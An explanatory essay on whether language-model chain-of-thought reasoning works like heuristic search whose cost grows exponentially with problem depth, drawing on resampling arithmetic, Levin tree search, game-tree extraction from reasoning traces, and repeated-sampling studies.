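# Chain-of-Thought Reasoning as Heuristic Search: Does Its Cost Explode on Hard Problems?

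## Why treating reasoning as search predicts exponential cost

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Like every language model, a reasoning model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The text it writes before the answer is its chain of thought.

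For years, developers improved models mainly by using more computation in training. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* describes another way, which is to let the model reason for longer when it is used. This is called test-time compute, and it is usually measured in tokens or dollars. One way to use more of it is to generate a longer chain. Another is to generate many chains, since a model's output is partly random and asking the same question twice will usually produce two different chains. A user can generate a thousand candidates, either whole solutions or fragments, which is called sampling, and then keep the one that looks best, which is called selection.

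Selecting among candidates requires a way to judge them. A verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, and a perfect verifier never errs. Software that checks formal proofs comes close. Often the only guide is a plausibility signal, which ranks candidates without proving any of them right. Examples include the model's own probability for the text, the number of candidates that reach the same answer, and a score from a second trained model.

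A post on the forum LessWrong, *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, illustrates the process with a small puzzle. Seven cards lie in a circle, and the task is to number them so that exactly four cards have two neighbours with equal numbers, and those four sit side by side. A first thought is to make nearly all of them 0, but six zeros and one other number give five such cards. The condition only compares cards two places apart, which suggests alternating 0 and 1. That almost works, and changing the last card to a third value solves the puzzle: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. Early GPT-4 guessed immediately and got it wrong. A version from a few months later wrote out a chain of reasoning and usually still got it wrong. The models of the o3 generation wrote a chain, tested the conclusion, and went back when it failed.

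Writing out intermediate steps helps because one pass through a language model's network has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot in general carry out a computation whose number of steps grows with the problem. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that, in an idealised setting, a model that may write t intermediate tokens can simulate any computation of t steps. They define reasoning itself as search, a sequence of states in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what the search has found so far.

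The written chain is not a transcript of the computation, though. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2024 finding that strings of meaningless dots could work in place of a readable chain. Counting sentences therefore doesn't measure depth, which below means the number of dependent steps that must all be right for a solution to be right.

### Reasoning in the vocabulary of search

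A search problem has a starting state, a rule that produces the successors of any state, and a test for whether a state is a goal. The states form a tree. If each state has b successors, called the branching factor, then a goal at depth d is one of roughly b^d states at that level. Heuristic search uses an estimate of how promising each state is, called a heuristic, to choose which branch to explore first.

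*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes language-model reasoning in these terms. A "thought" is a stretch of text that the model writes in one go, and a state is the problem plus the thoughts so far. The model generates successors by proposing next thoughts, and either the model or an outside scorer provides the heuristic. An ordinary chain of thought follows one path down the tree without backtracking. Tree of Thoughts, a framework from 2023, keeps several paths open and can backtrack. The number of possible next thoughts at each state is about the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the thought's length, so practical systems sample only a handful. This keeps the tree manageable but may miss the right step.

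A perfect heuristic would make search unnecessary, since the solver could go straight to the goal in d steps. An imperfect one helps less. A tree with ten branches at every state and a goal at depth 20 has 10^20 paths. A heuristic that safely discards seven of every ten branches leaves 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. But at depth 40 the same heuristic leaves about 10^19 paths, nearly as many as the depth-20 tree had without it. If the solver can instead recognise a winning position ten levels before the end, the depth-20 search shrinks to 10^10 paths, but the count still grows tenfold with each further level. A heuristic eliminates the exponential growth only if the total number of wrong turns stays bounded however deep the tree goes.

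When the compute a search needs grows exponentially with depth, the depth it reaches grows only logarithmically with its compute budget. A search that can examine N states, with b live branches per state, reaches depth log N / log b. With three live branches per state, each doubling of the budget adds about 0.63 of a level. If every level is worth about the same to the user, the benefit also grows with the logarithm of the budget.

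Picking the best of N independent proposals also tends to give returns no better than logarithmic, even without a tree. Suppose the quality X of a proposal is random, selection is flawless, and the average of exp(tX) is finite for some t > 0. By Jensen's inequality, exp(t · expected maximum) is at most the expected value of exp(t · max). That is at most N times the average of exp(tX), because a maximum of positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. The expected maximum therefore grows no faster than log N. If quality is normally distributed, the best choice of t gives a tighter bound of √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, which is about 3.0 for a hundred proposals and 4.3 for ten thousand. Returns can be much better than logarithmic if quality has a heavy tail, so that a rare proposal is thousands of times better than a typical one, and someone can recognise it. They can also be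 better if each extra level of depth is worth more than the last.

### The claim and the people who make it

In its strongest form, the claim is that a hard problem needs a long series of dependent steps, and at some of them the model does not know what to do and can only propose things that look plausible. Proposing and ranking candidates is heuristic search, and because the heuristic is imperfect, each additional step multiplies the number of candidates needed. Better models and cheaper chips increase the number of feasible steps by only a few at a time, and the problems people care about most need far more.

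This argument has no single standard source. Its best-known precursor is one that Yann LeCun made in 2023, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) restates: if each token has an error probability e, the chance that a sequence of n tokens is correct decays as (1 − e)^n. This describes the reliability of one answer, not how much computation retrying would take. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) also derives a probability of correct reasoning that falls exponentially with length. The LessWrong post argues informally that one wrong step makes the whole chain fail, and treats long sequential reasoning as the main obstacle between language models and general intelligence. Its author estimated that models of that generation could manage about four consecutive steps, but admitted that the number was arbitrary and that the skill might be "a single trick" after which progress is quick. The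 description of o3 as a search over chains of thought comes from François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive cost from reliability most explicitly, in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*. They assume that the accuracy of a complete run falls as e^(−λN) with the number of steps N, and that the length of a run grows in proportion to N. The cost of restarting from scratch until a run succeeds is then proportional to N · e^(λN). They present this as an idealisation and use it to motivate their main subject, how to avoid restarting.

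### What resampling costs, and what checks save

Let the per-step success rate p be the probability that the model gets a step right given that all the earlier steps are right. A complete run of d steps then succeeds with probability p^d. If runs are independent, the expected number of runs until the first success is 1/p^d.

For d = 100 and p = 0.9, p^d is about 0.0000266, so the expected number of full attempts is about 38,000. A 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes about three times as many. Raising p to 0.99 reduces the expected number to about 3, so a difference of nine percentage points per step changes the expected number of attempts by a factor of almost 14,000. Doubling d squares the expected number. At 200 steps, it is 1.4 billion for p = 0.9 and between 7 and 8 for p = 0.99. At 1,000 steps, it is about 23,000 even for p = 0.99.

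All this assumes that nobody checks the work until the end. Suppose instead that a perfect verifier checks every step, and the model redoes each step until the verifier accepts it. Each step takes 1/p tries on average, so d steps take d/p tries in total, which grows linearly with d, not exponentially. For d = 100, that is about 111 tries at p = 0.9 and 101 at p = 0.99.

Most real cases fall somewhere between. If a perfect check comes after every m steps, each block of m steps needs p^(−m) attempts, and the expected total is d · p^(−m) steps. For a solution of 100 steps:

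| Steps between checks | Expected steps, p = 0.9 | Expected steps, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 10 | 287 | 111 |
| 50 | 19,400 | 165 |
| 100 (end only) | 3.8 million | 273 |

The number of steps generated grows exponentially with m, the distance between checks, but only linearly with the total depth d when m is fixed. At p = 0.9, a ten-thousand-step problem with a perfect check every ten steps requires generating about 29,000 steps, while a two-hundred-step problem with no check before the end requires about 280 billion. At p = 0.99, the longer problem requires more steps, about 11,000 compared with 1,500, because the exponential factor is still small at two hundred steps.

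Liu and colleagues use a small example to show that complete resampling wastes correct work whenever the rest of a run fails. The model gets two attempts at a problem with two subproblems, each of which it solves half the time. If a single run has to solve both, the chance of success is 0.4375. If the solver can combine correct answers from the two runs, the chance is 0.5625.

They also consider a solver that can retry each step only a limited number of times. Suppose there are 100 steps with at most 12 tries each, and a check that rejects half of all tries, with an error rate of at most 0.0002 among the results it accepts. The whole chain is then correct with probability above 0.956 and takes fewer than 200 tries on average. The probabilities are hypothetical, and the paper's experiments do not test the theorem directly. The low error rate matters because retries don't fix mistakes that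 the check has accepted.

The formula p^(−d) implies that a solver with no intermediate checks can reach a depth of about ln K / (−ln p) in K attempts. Doubling K therefore adds a fixed number of steps, 6.6 at p = 0.9 and 69 at p = 0.99. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the depth reachable with the same K.

### The same cost from Levin tree search

Resampling keeps no information between attempts, so it may draw the same failed chain many times. Levin tree search is a good test of whether a more systematic search could avoid exponential growth, because a theorem bounds the number of nodes it expands before reaching a solution.

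*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method from an older idea of Leonid Levin's. The search uses a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next step, and the probability π(n) of a node n is the product of the probabilities along its path. The algorithm always expands the open node with the smallest value of depth divided by probability, d(n)/π(n). If it always expanded the most probable node instead, it could follow an endless path on which π(n) stays at one half and never reach a goal in another branch with probability one quarter. Dividing depth by probability prevents this because the value grows as the path gets deeper, so the search eventually turns to the other branch.

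By the theorem, the search expands at most d(n*)/π(n*) nodes before it reaches a solution n*. To prove this, let c = d(n*)/π(n*), the solution's cost. Every leaf of the tree explored so far has a cost of at most c, so its depth is at most c times its probability. The number of nodes in the tree is at most the sum of the depths of its leaves, and the leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1, so the tree has at most c nodes.

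Suppose the policy is a model that gives the right step probability p each time. The path then has probability p^d, and the bound is d/p^d nodes. Resampling needs 1/p^d attempts of d steps each, which gives the same total, 3.8 million for the 100-step case. Orseau and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form for repeated sampling, except that the probability in the denominator is summed over all reachable solutions.

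The argument also needs a lower bound, because an upper bound cannot show that a cost is high. For a binary tree and a uniform policy, *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) gives a lower bound of 2^d · d/(d + 1) − 1 expansions for a target at depth d. At depth 100, that is about 99 per cent of the whole tree. So with an uninformative policy, the search cost does grow exponentially with depth.

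With an informative heuristic, the exponential growth in attempts can be partly an artifact of random sampling. Suppose p = 0.9 at every step and the right step is always the model's first choice. Then a solver that always takes the most probable step arrives after 100 steps, and the 38,000 attempts are needed only because the solver samples at random. Suppose instead that the model ranks a wrong step first at one point in ten. Taking the first choice now always fails, so the solver has to search and the extra attempts are necessary. A measured success rate of 0.9 is compatible with both cases, so anyone who puts a measured p into the formula should find out which one holds.

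Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, ran Levin tree search with a language model's own probabilities as the policy. On block-stacking, logic and sorting tasks, with four models and a fixed number of queries, it matched or beat two searches that use extra queries to score states. Part of the reason is that depth-first search commits too early. Given a 51 per cent preference for one branch, it may explore everything below that branch before it tries the other. A weaker form of the bound holds for the sampled tree. It limits the number of expansions needed to reach some finished answer in the tree, but that answer may be wrong.

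### Where the assumptions give way

The formula p^(−d) rests on several assumptions, and real problems violate all of them somewhere.

If p at each step is the chance of success given that every earlier step was correct, the product of these chances is the exact probability of a flawless run, even when errors are not independent. Critics, who usually attack the independence assumption first, are therefore only half right. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) wrongly argues that assuming independent errors at a constant rate gives an upper bound on success, because an error at one step makes the next step harder. What happens after the first error doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run, and if errors cluster while their average rate stays the same, more runs avoid them entirely. With an average error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, 37 per cent of runs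 are flawless if errors are independent, compared with about 90 per cent if they come in bursts of ten. The paper's illustration of compounding is still sound. On a puzzle whose shortest solution has 1,023 moves, an error rate of one in a thousand lowers the chance of a perfect run to about 0.36.

Dependence between attempts is more damaging. A model that misunderstands a problem will misunderstand it again on the next try. Liu and colleagues gave eight reasoning models 250 pairs of mathematics problems and counted a success only if one run solved both. The models averaged 8.2 per cent with a single run and 33.3 per cent with the largest budget, which was 128 runs for seven of the models and 32 for the eighth. If every pair had the same 8.2 per cent chance, 32 runs would have solved more than 90 per cent of them. The comparison is rough, since the single runs used different sampling settings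 and a length cap cut off long solutions, but the gap is far too wide for a single success rate to explain. Some pairs are easy, and for others the chance per run is so close to zero that the exponential formula is too optimistic.

The probability p is not constant either. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* assumes that the probability of a correct step at position l is proportional to e^(−l). The paper offers this as a simplifying hypothesis, and it is hard to believe if taken literally. Since no probability exceeds 1, the tenth step would be correct less than once in 8,000 tries. *Beyond Exponential Decay* instead cites evidence gathered by the writer Gwern that error rates fall at certain points in a sequence. Later steps become easier once a model has written down a good plan or a correct intermediate result.

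The simple model treats every mistake as fatal, but language models of the o3 generation go back over their work within a single chain. Suppose a model errs at 10 per cent of steps and corrects nine out of ten errors. About 1 per cent of steps then end in an uncorrected mistake, and the 100-step problem needs roughly 3 attempts instead of 38,000, though each chain is longer. Self-correction therefore raises p, the success rate per step. The number of attempts still grows exponentially with depth, but the growth can be slow enough not to matter at any depth of practical interest.

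Many problems also have more than one solution. The number of samples needed depends on the combined probability of all the correct paths, as the companion theorem says, so a problem with a million proofs of modest probability each may be easier than a problem with one. A model can also reach the same position by different routes. Consider walks on a grid in which each of 100 moves goes either up or to the right. There are 2^100 such walks, about 10^30, but they visit only 5,151 positions between them. A search that recognises positions it has already seen does a few thousand units of work. It is hard to recognise when two pieces of text describe the same underlying situation, but Sharon notes that language-model search could borrow this technique from classical search wherever the solver can tell that different sequences of thoughts lead to the same one.

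The prediction of exponential growth depends most on the assumption that nothing short of the finished solution has any value. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) examines how much partial signs of progress can help. In its main example, the solution is one leaf of a binary tree of depth 100, and without further information any algorithm must search 2^100 leaves in the worst case. Suppose a thousand nodes at depth 50 are marked as clues, and the solution is known to lie below one of them. A search can first find all the clues and then explore below each in turn, which takes about 1001 × 2^51 node visits. This is about 560 billion times fewer than 2^100, even though 999 of the clues are false leads. In the best case, the paper's algorithm reduces a search time of T to about q · T^(1/q), where q is the number of points from which it can start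 afresh. A useful lemma in a proof can serve as a clue, as can a hard constraint that the solver has satisfied.

They also prove that if each of q clues lies within a levels of an earlier one, and the solution lies within a levels of some clue, then every search algorithm needs at least (q + 1) · 2^(a−1) visits on average, even if it knows in advance where all the clues are. The exponent now depends on a, the longest stretch without guidance. This agrees with the table of checks above and suggests a better version of the original claim, which is that the number of visits grows exponentially with how far a solver must go before it can tell whether it is on the right track.

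A more radical objection is that good reasoning is hardly search at all. A strong chess player in a sharp position may notice that the opponent has one defence, look only for moves that rule it out, and find a single move. The player avoids branching by discovering constraints in that particular position. A solver with enough of this skill has a small branching factor almost everywhere. The objection does not refute the arithmetic, but it implies that p and b depend on the solver's understanding and need not stay fixed.

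### Three meanings of "fundamental limit"

People who call exponential cost a fundamental limit on reasoning models may mean any of three things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

One is a worst-case theorem about a class of problems. The lower bound for trees with clues is of this type, and it covers every algorithm, including those nobody has invented. Only a proof can establish such a limit, because a benchmark failure never rules out a better method. For many natural problems there is no proof, and the case for hardness rests on unproved conjectures. The main one is P ≠ NP, which says that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. If it is true, searching for a formal proof of limited length is one of the hard problems. But a worst-case theorem doesn't show that the cases people care about are close to the worst case. Mathematicians do not pick their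 conjectures at random, and the proofs they find tend to be full of lemmas, which can serve as clues. To apply the theorem to the problems of interest, someone would have to show that they contain long stretches without clues.

Another is a ceiling for a fixed model and a fixed method. An experimenter can test for it by holding both constant, varying the depth of the problem, and recording how many attempts a success takes. If the logarithm of that number rises linearly with depth, the cost is exponential and the slope gives p. If success stops rising however large the budget, the limit is stricter than exponential cost, and there is probably some step that the model never gets right. Changing the method but not the model, for example by adding checks between steps, shows whether the ceiling comes from the method or the model. A ceiling that moves with every new release still limits the current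 model, but it is a poor basis for a forecast.

The last limit is a price that nobody will pay. Success keeps rising with the budget until somebody decides to stop, and no theorem determines where that happens. At a dollar an attempt, 38,000 attempts would be worth buying for a famous open problem but not for a homework exercise. Falling prices relax this limit, but only slowly if cost grows exponentially, since halving the price of a token is the same as doubling the budget and buys 6.6 extra steps at p = 0.9. Cutting the error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent makes the reachable depth about ten times as great. When the price of a given score drops, as it did after o3's first results on ARC-AGI, the cause could be cheaper tokens or a lower error rate, and the two imply very different things about the next problem.

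## Search trees extracted from a model's reasoning about a board game

The argument that computation explodes on hard problems treats a chain of thought as a search, and researchers can check whether that is accurate. Board games suit this test because every move has a name and it is clear which moves are replies to which. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a grid of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Pieces do not fall as they do in Connect Four, so a player may take any empty square. There are 1,260 ways to play the first two moves and about 1.4 million ways to play the first four. Models have probably seen far less of this game in training than of chess or Go, so they are less able to rely on memory.

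Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games against each other. The developers of 13 of them, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, release only summaries of the models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14. These include versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of reasoning effort. The 14 models wrote 9,696 full traces, where a trace is the text a model writes before one move.

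GPT-5 then converted each trace into a tree of the moves considered in it. Candidate first moves form the top level, the opponent's possible replies come below them, and so on. To check these trees, a person made trees by hand for 140 traces. The two versions had the same maximum depth in 98.6 per cent of traces and matched completely in 75 per cent. Those that didn't match typically differed by a single move. GPT-5 missed more moves at deeper levels, but it also added wrong ones there at a similar rate, so the method does not seem to make traces look shallower than they are.

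The trees were wide and shallow. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves ahead across models, with a mean of 1.78. The hand-transcribed traces contained 800 candidate first moves, 186 replies and 164 moves beyond that. A typical trace considered five or six first moves, but only about one reply for every four of them. Each level had fewer nodes than the one above, whereas in a search that grows exponentially each level has more.

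Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote larger trees and won more at high effort than at medium effort, with the same weights. Breadth, the number of first moves considered, predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025). Depth did not significantly predict it after controlling for breadth (p = 0.82). But the regression covered only 14 models, and breadth and depth tended to rise together, so depth could still have a modest benefit.

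### Does the lookahead affect the move?

A model might write out a long line of play that has no effect on the move it chooses. To test for this, Chen and colleagues compared rules for predicting which move a model would choose from its own tree. All the rules score a position by counting each player's open lines of two, three or four pieces, with a bonus for central squares. The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the branches and passes the values back up, assuming each player picks the best move for itself. The myopic rule scores only the position right after each candidate move.

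The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. It alone was right 1,236 times, compared with 512 times for the full-tree rule alone. Another rule had an adjustable weight on deeper positions, and the best-fitting weight was close to zero for every model. With a more general way of scoring positions, three models had best-fitting weights between 0.21 and 0.44, including both versions of GPT-OSS-120B.

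"Myopic" is a little misleading, though. An opponent with an open line of three can win on the next move, so a rule that counts such lines already looks ahead in part. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games. The full-tree rule is also at a disadvantage, because it judges some candidates by the worst reply in the trace and others by the immediate position, when the model wrote no reply to them.

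In an experiment on three of the models that doesn't depend on these rules, the researchers deleted parts of a trace, fed the rest back and had the model choose again without further reasoning. When they deleted the final decision and everything about the chosen move, the move changed in 32 to 60 per cent of turns, depending on the model. Restoring only the paragraphs about the chosen move that mention no later moves cut this to between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent. Also restoring paragraphs about the opponent's replies reduced it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. When the researchers instead deleted only the longest discussion of a rejected move, the chosen move changed in at most 1.2 per cent of turns.

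So the deeper text added little once the models had the shallow text. But a restored paragraph can contain a verdict on the move that the model reached after looking further ahead, so the deeper analysis may already have influenced the restored text.

### The comparison with people

The human figures come from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which fitted a heuristic-search program to people's moves in the same game and inferred a planning depth of four to six moves. Over five sessions, 30 players became stronger and their inferred depth increased. Novices seem to plan less. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the shallow simulation of people new to a game with an expert program that searches about five moves deep.

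Chen and colleagues conclude that human expertise comes mainly from deeper search, while language models write out deep lines of play but fail to use them. The human study only partly supports the claim about people. Its players gained about 90 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and the researchers attributed 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The estimated depth of four to six moves is also higher than players' own accounts suggest, and the fitted program often keeps searching without changing its choice. The size of the gap between four to six moves and 1.78 means little, because one figure describes a program's inferred search and the other describes what a model wrote down.

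### How the chance of success moves along a trace

A game tree shows which options a model wrote down, but not which parts of the text helped. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured which parts help in mathematics. They define the potential of a partial chain as the probability that the model reaches the correct answer by continuing from it. To estimate this probability, they cut a chain short, let the model finish it 128 times and count the correct answers.

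If every step were equally hard, with success rate p, the potential after k of d steps would be p^(d−k), and each step would multiply it by 1/p. A sudden jump marks a step at which most attempts fail. The average potential over all traces stays constant, because the chance of success now is the average of the chances after each possible next token. Among traces that end correctly, the potential rises on average, but it can still fall during any single trace.

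The main data are correct answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition with whole-number answers. The researchers left out problems that a model always solved.

| Model | Steady rise | Sharp drop | Sharp rise | Very late jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 9.5% | 62% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 33% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 40% | 37% | 5% |
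| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 15% | 41% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 18% | 36% | 0% |

For every model, fewer than half of the correct traces rose steadily. Both Llama models, which are not reasoning models, had more sharp drops than Qwen3-32B, although Bachmann and colleagues say that reasoning models go off on harmful tangents more often.

In one trace by Qwen2.5-7B, on a problem about the dimensions of a box, the potential fell when the model tried a standard inequality that gives too weak a bound. It rose when the model noticed that two of the unknowns must be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last jump came from arithmetic that looks easier than what the model had just done. People can't always predict which steps are hard for a model, so counting the steps that look difficult is a poor way to estimate depth.

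Very late jumps were mostly lucky guesses. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B produced a long trace that made no progress, then answered 80 and wrote that its reasoning did not support the number. Such guesses inflate any score that counts a problem as solved when at least one of many samples has the right answer.

The researchers also built chains by sampling several continuations at each point and keeping the one with the highest potential. In these chains, the potential rose steadily, without the detours. This is heuristic search with a very good heuristic, but nobody could use it on an unsolved problem, because measuring the potential requires the answer.

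The jumps suggest that d should count hard steps, not lines of text. If one step succeeds once in 50 tries and the rest are nearly certain, a solver needs about 50 attempts whether the solution has 20 steps or 200. Checking right after the hard step would avoid most of the wasted work.

### Backtracking and checking as trained habits

A model can recover from a mistake only if it tends to notice it and go back. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied where that tendency comes from. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores and were trained with the same reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what earned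 a reward. Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30 per cent.

Qwen already checked its results and backtracked before this training, while Llama rarely did. When Llama was first trained on example solutions that contained these habits, it matched Qwen after the same reinforcement learning. Examples of equal length filled with placeholder tokens left it at 30 to 35 per cent, so longer output alone did not help. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking. It weakened working backwards from the target and setting subgoals, except when the examples had paired one of these two with backtracking alone.

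This supports describing reasoning as search, since a search checks and backtracks at a dead end. It also means that p depends partly on training. However, the experiment used two small models and one puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and a habit of checking helps less when the model cannot verify its result.

### Does the text reflect the computation?

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) object to this whole way of reading traces and urge researchers to stop treating them as thoughts. They accept that writing a trace improves a model's answers but deny that the trace's apparent meaning explains why. Their best evidence comes from small models trained to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. Since A* has exact rules, a program can test whether each trace is valid. The validity of a trace was only loosely correlated with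 the correctness of the path that followed. Models trained on traces swapped between mazes did at least as well as models trained on the right ones. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed swapped and correct traces.

The length of a trace also did not reliably indicate difficulty. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces for an open field with no walls, where A* needs almost no search, and still failed. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the text may work like an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more likely, whatever it appears to mean. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30 to 60 per cent of the "thinking steps" in open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

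The swapped traces are a serious problem for reading a trace as a record of the search behind the answer, but they don't show that a trace's content is irrelevant once a model is trained. The four-in-a-row experiment changed the text at the time of use, and deleting the passage about the chosen move had a far larger effect than deleting one about a rejected move. Bachmann and colleagues found that the first 20 per cent of a stronger model's trace let a weaker model solve problems it had failed before, even when the models came from different developers. Some of their tests used summaries written after the stronger model had finished, so the opening may already have reflected the answer, but others used the original traces.

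The three models in the game experiment still chose the same move in 40 to 68 per cent of turns when all the text about it was removed. The written tree is probably best treated as partial evidence about the search, because it shows some of the options that influenced the answer but omits whatever the network computes without writing it down.

Newer models may differ. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that a training quirk in now-obsolete models caused the earlier critical results by Apple researchers, and that models since GPT-5.5 do not have the quirk. Outsiders can't repeat the tree analysis on newer models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because these companies do not publish their models' raw chains of thought.

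### Narrowing the options

Research on chess gives some support to the objection that good reasoners need little search. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes *template theory*, which holds that experts remember typical arrangements of pieces and the moves that usually suit them. Mathematical insight can also make search unnecessary. Bachmann and colleagues give the identity n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)². Anyone who knows it can find the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 without multiplying the four numbers, because the root is 28² + 3 × 28 + 1 = 869.

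The four-in-a-row results are mixed. For models that considered few first moves, knowing which moves they considered greatly improved the prediction of their final choice, so much of the decision was made in proposing candidates. But the models with the most wins considered more candidates. A short list helps only if it includes the right move, and these models were apparently not good enough at proposing moves to rely on a short list, though a stronger model might be.

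### What broad but shallow search costs

Scoring ten first moves takes ten evaluations, while following ten options at each of five levels takes 100,000. A model that searches broadly but not deeply therefore avoids exponential growth in computation within a single trace. The number of traces needed can still grow exponentially, because a shallow search picks the wrong step more often and a long solution needs every step to be right.

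Suppose each proposal has a one in five chance of being the right step, independently of the others, and the model picks the right step 95 per cent of the time when it is on the list. With ten proposals per step, the chance p of taking the right step is about 0.85, and a 100-step solution with no intermediate checks takes about 14 million attempts on average. With 20 proposals, p is about 0.94 and the average falls to about 540 attempts. Adding more proposals soon stops helping, because even an unlimited list leaves p at 0.95 and the average at about 170 attempts. That limit assumes that a longer list does not make the choice harder.

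A broad search can also fail because the model overlooks branches. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) considers a solver with ample time that keeps the branch leading to a given solution with probability q at each decision. It gives the solver's chance of finding at least one of m solutions in a binary tree of depth d as 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m. For q = 0.9 and ten solutions, the chance is 99 per cent at depth 10 but less than 6 per cent at depth 50, so tests on shallow problems can make an unreliable searcher look almost perfect. The true figures are somewhat lower, because the formula treats paths to different solutions as independent when they share early branches.

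Lu and colleagues also asked six models, including o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items with repeats. All six missed a larger share of the orderings as the lists became longer. In other puzzles, models returned to combinations they had already tried, and one repeated a loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. The listing task tests the ability to sustain a long output as well as search, since the output grows quickly. The models date from early 2025 or before.

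A shallow searcher does worst when the right step looks bad at first, like a chess sacrifice whose benefit appears several moves later. Proposing more steps doesn't help if the model rejects the right one every time. Looking further ahead could help only if the model can predict and judge later positions well enough to act on them. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be sensible for a model to ignore its own deep lines if it can't track the board reliably after a few moves. In that case, writing longer lines would use more compute without raising p, and a more accurate way to judge positions or an outside check on where a line leads would help more.

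## Repeated sampling when a perfect verifier is available

When a proof checker or a test suite can judge each attempt, a model can keep trying until one passes. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works. The title refers to the theorem that a monkey typing at random forever would eventually produce any given text. Similarly, a model that gives every sequence some probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts, so the important question is how many it needs.

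AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, had already used repeated sampling, and its results kept improving up to a million samples per problem. Brown and colleagues tried the method on five tasks with several families of models and looked for a general law. Later researchers have reused their data.

| Task | What the model must produce | Problems | Attempts | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
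| GSM8K | Answer to a primary-school word problem | 128 | 10,000 | Known answer |
| MATH | Answer to a harder word problem | 128 | 10,000 | Known answer |
| MiniF2F-MATH | Formal proof in the language Lean | 130 | 10,000 | Proof checker |
| CodeContests | Competition program | 140 | 10,000 | Test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite | Repair of a reported fault in real software | 300 | 250 | Unit tests |

None of the models were reasoning models. The main models were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which could use at most 512 tokens for a mathematics answer and 200 for a proof. On SWE-bench Lite, the model was DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, and each attempt was a whole session of reading and editing files. All attempts were independent of each other.

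Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, Brown and colleagues drew N samples for each problem and counted the C correct ones. The chance that k samples picked at random from the N are all wrong is the number of ways to choose k from the N − C wrong ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all N. The estimated coverage is one minus this chance, averaged over the problems.

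DeepSeek's model solved 15.9 per cent of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per problem and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43 per cent. When the Llama models generated 10,000 samples per word problem, at least one sample was correct on more than 95 per cent of the problems, but methods for choosing an answer without already knowing the correct one did far worse. Some very weak models made the largest relative gains. Gemma-2B went from 0.02 to 7.1 per cent on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27 to 57 per cent on MATH.

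But none of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Ten thousand failures in a row make it unlikely that a model's chance of solving a given problem was above about 0.0003 per attempt, but they don't prove that it was zero.

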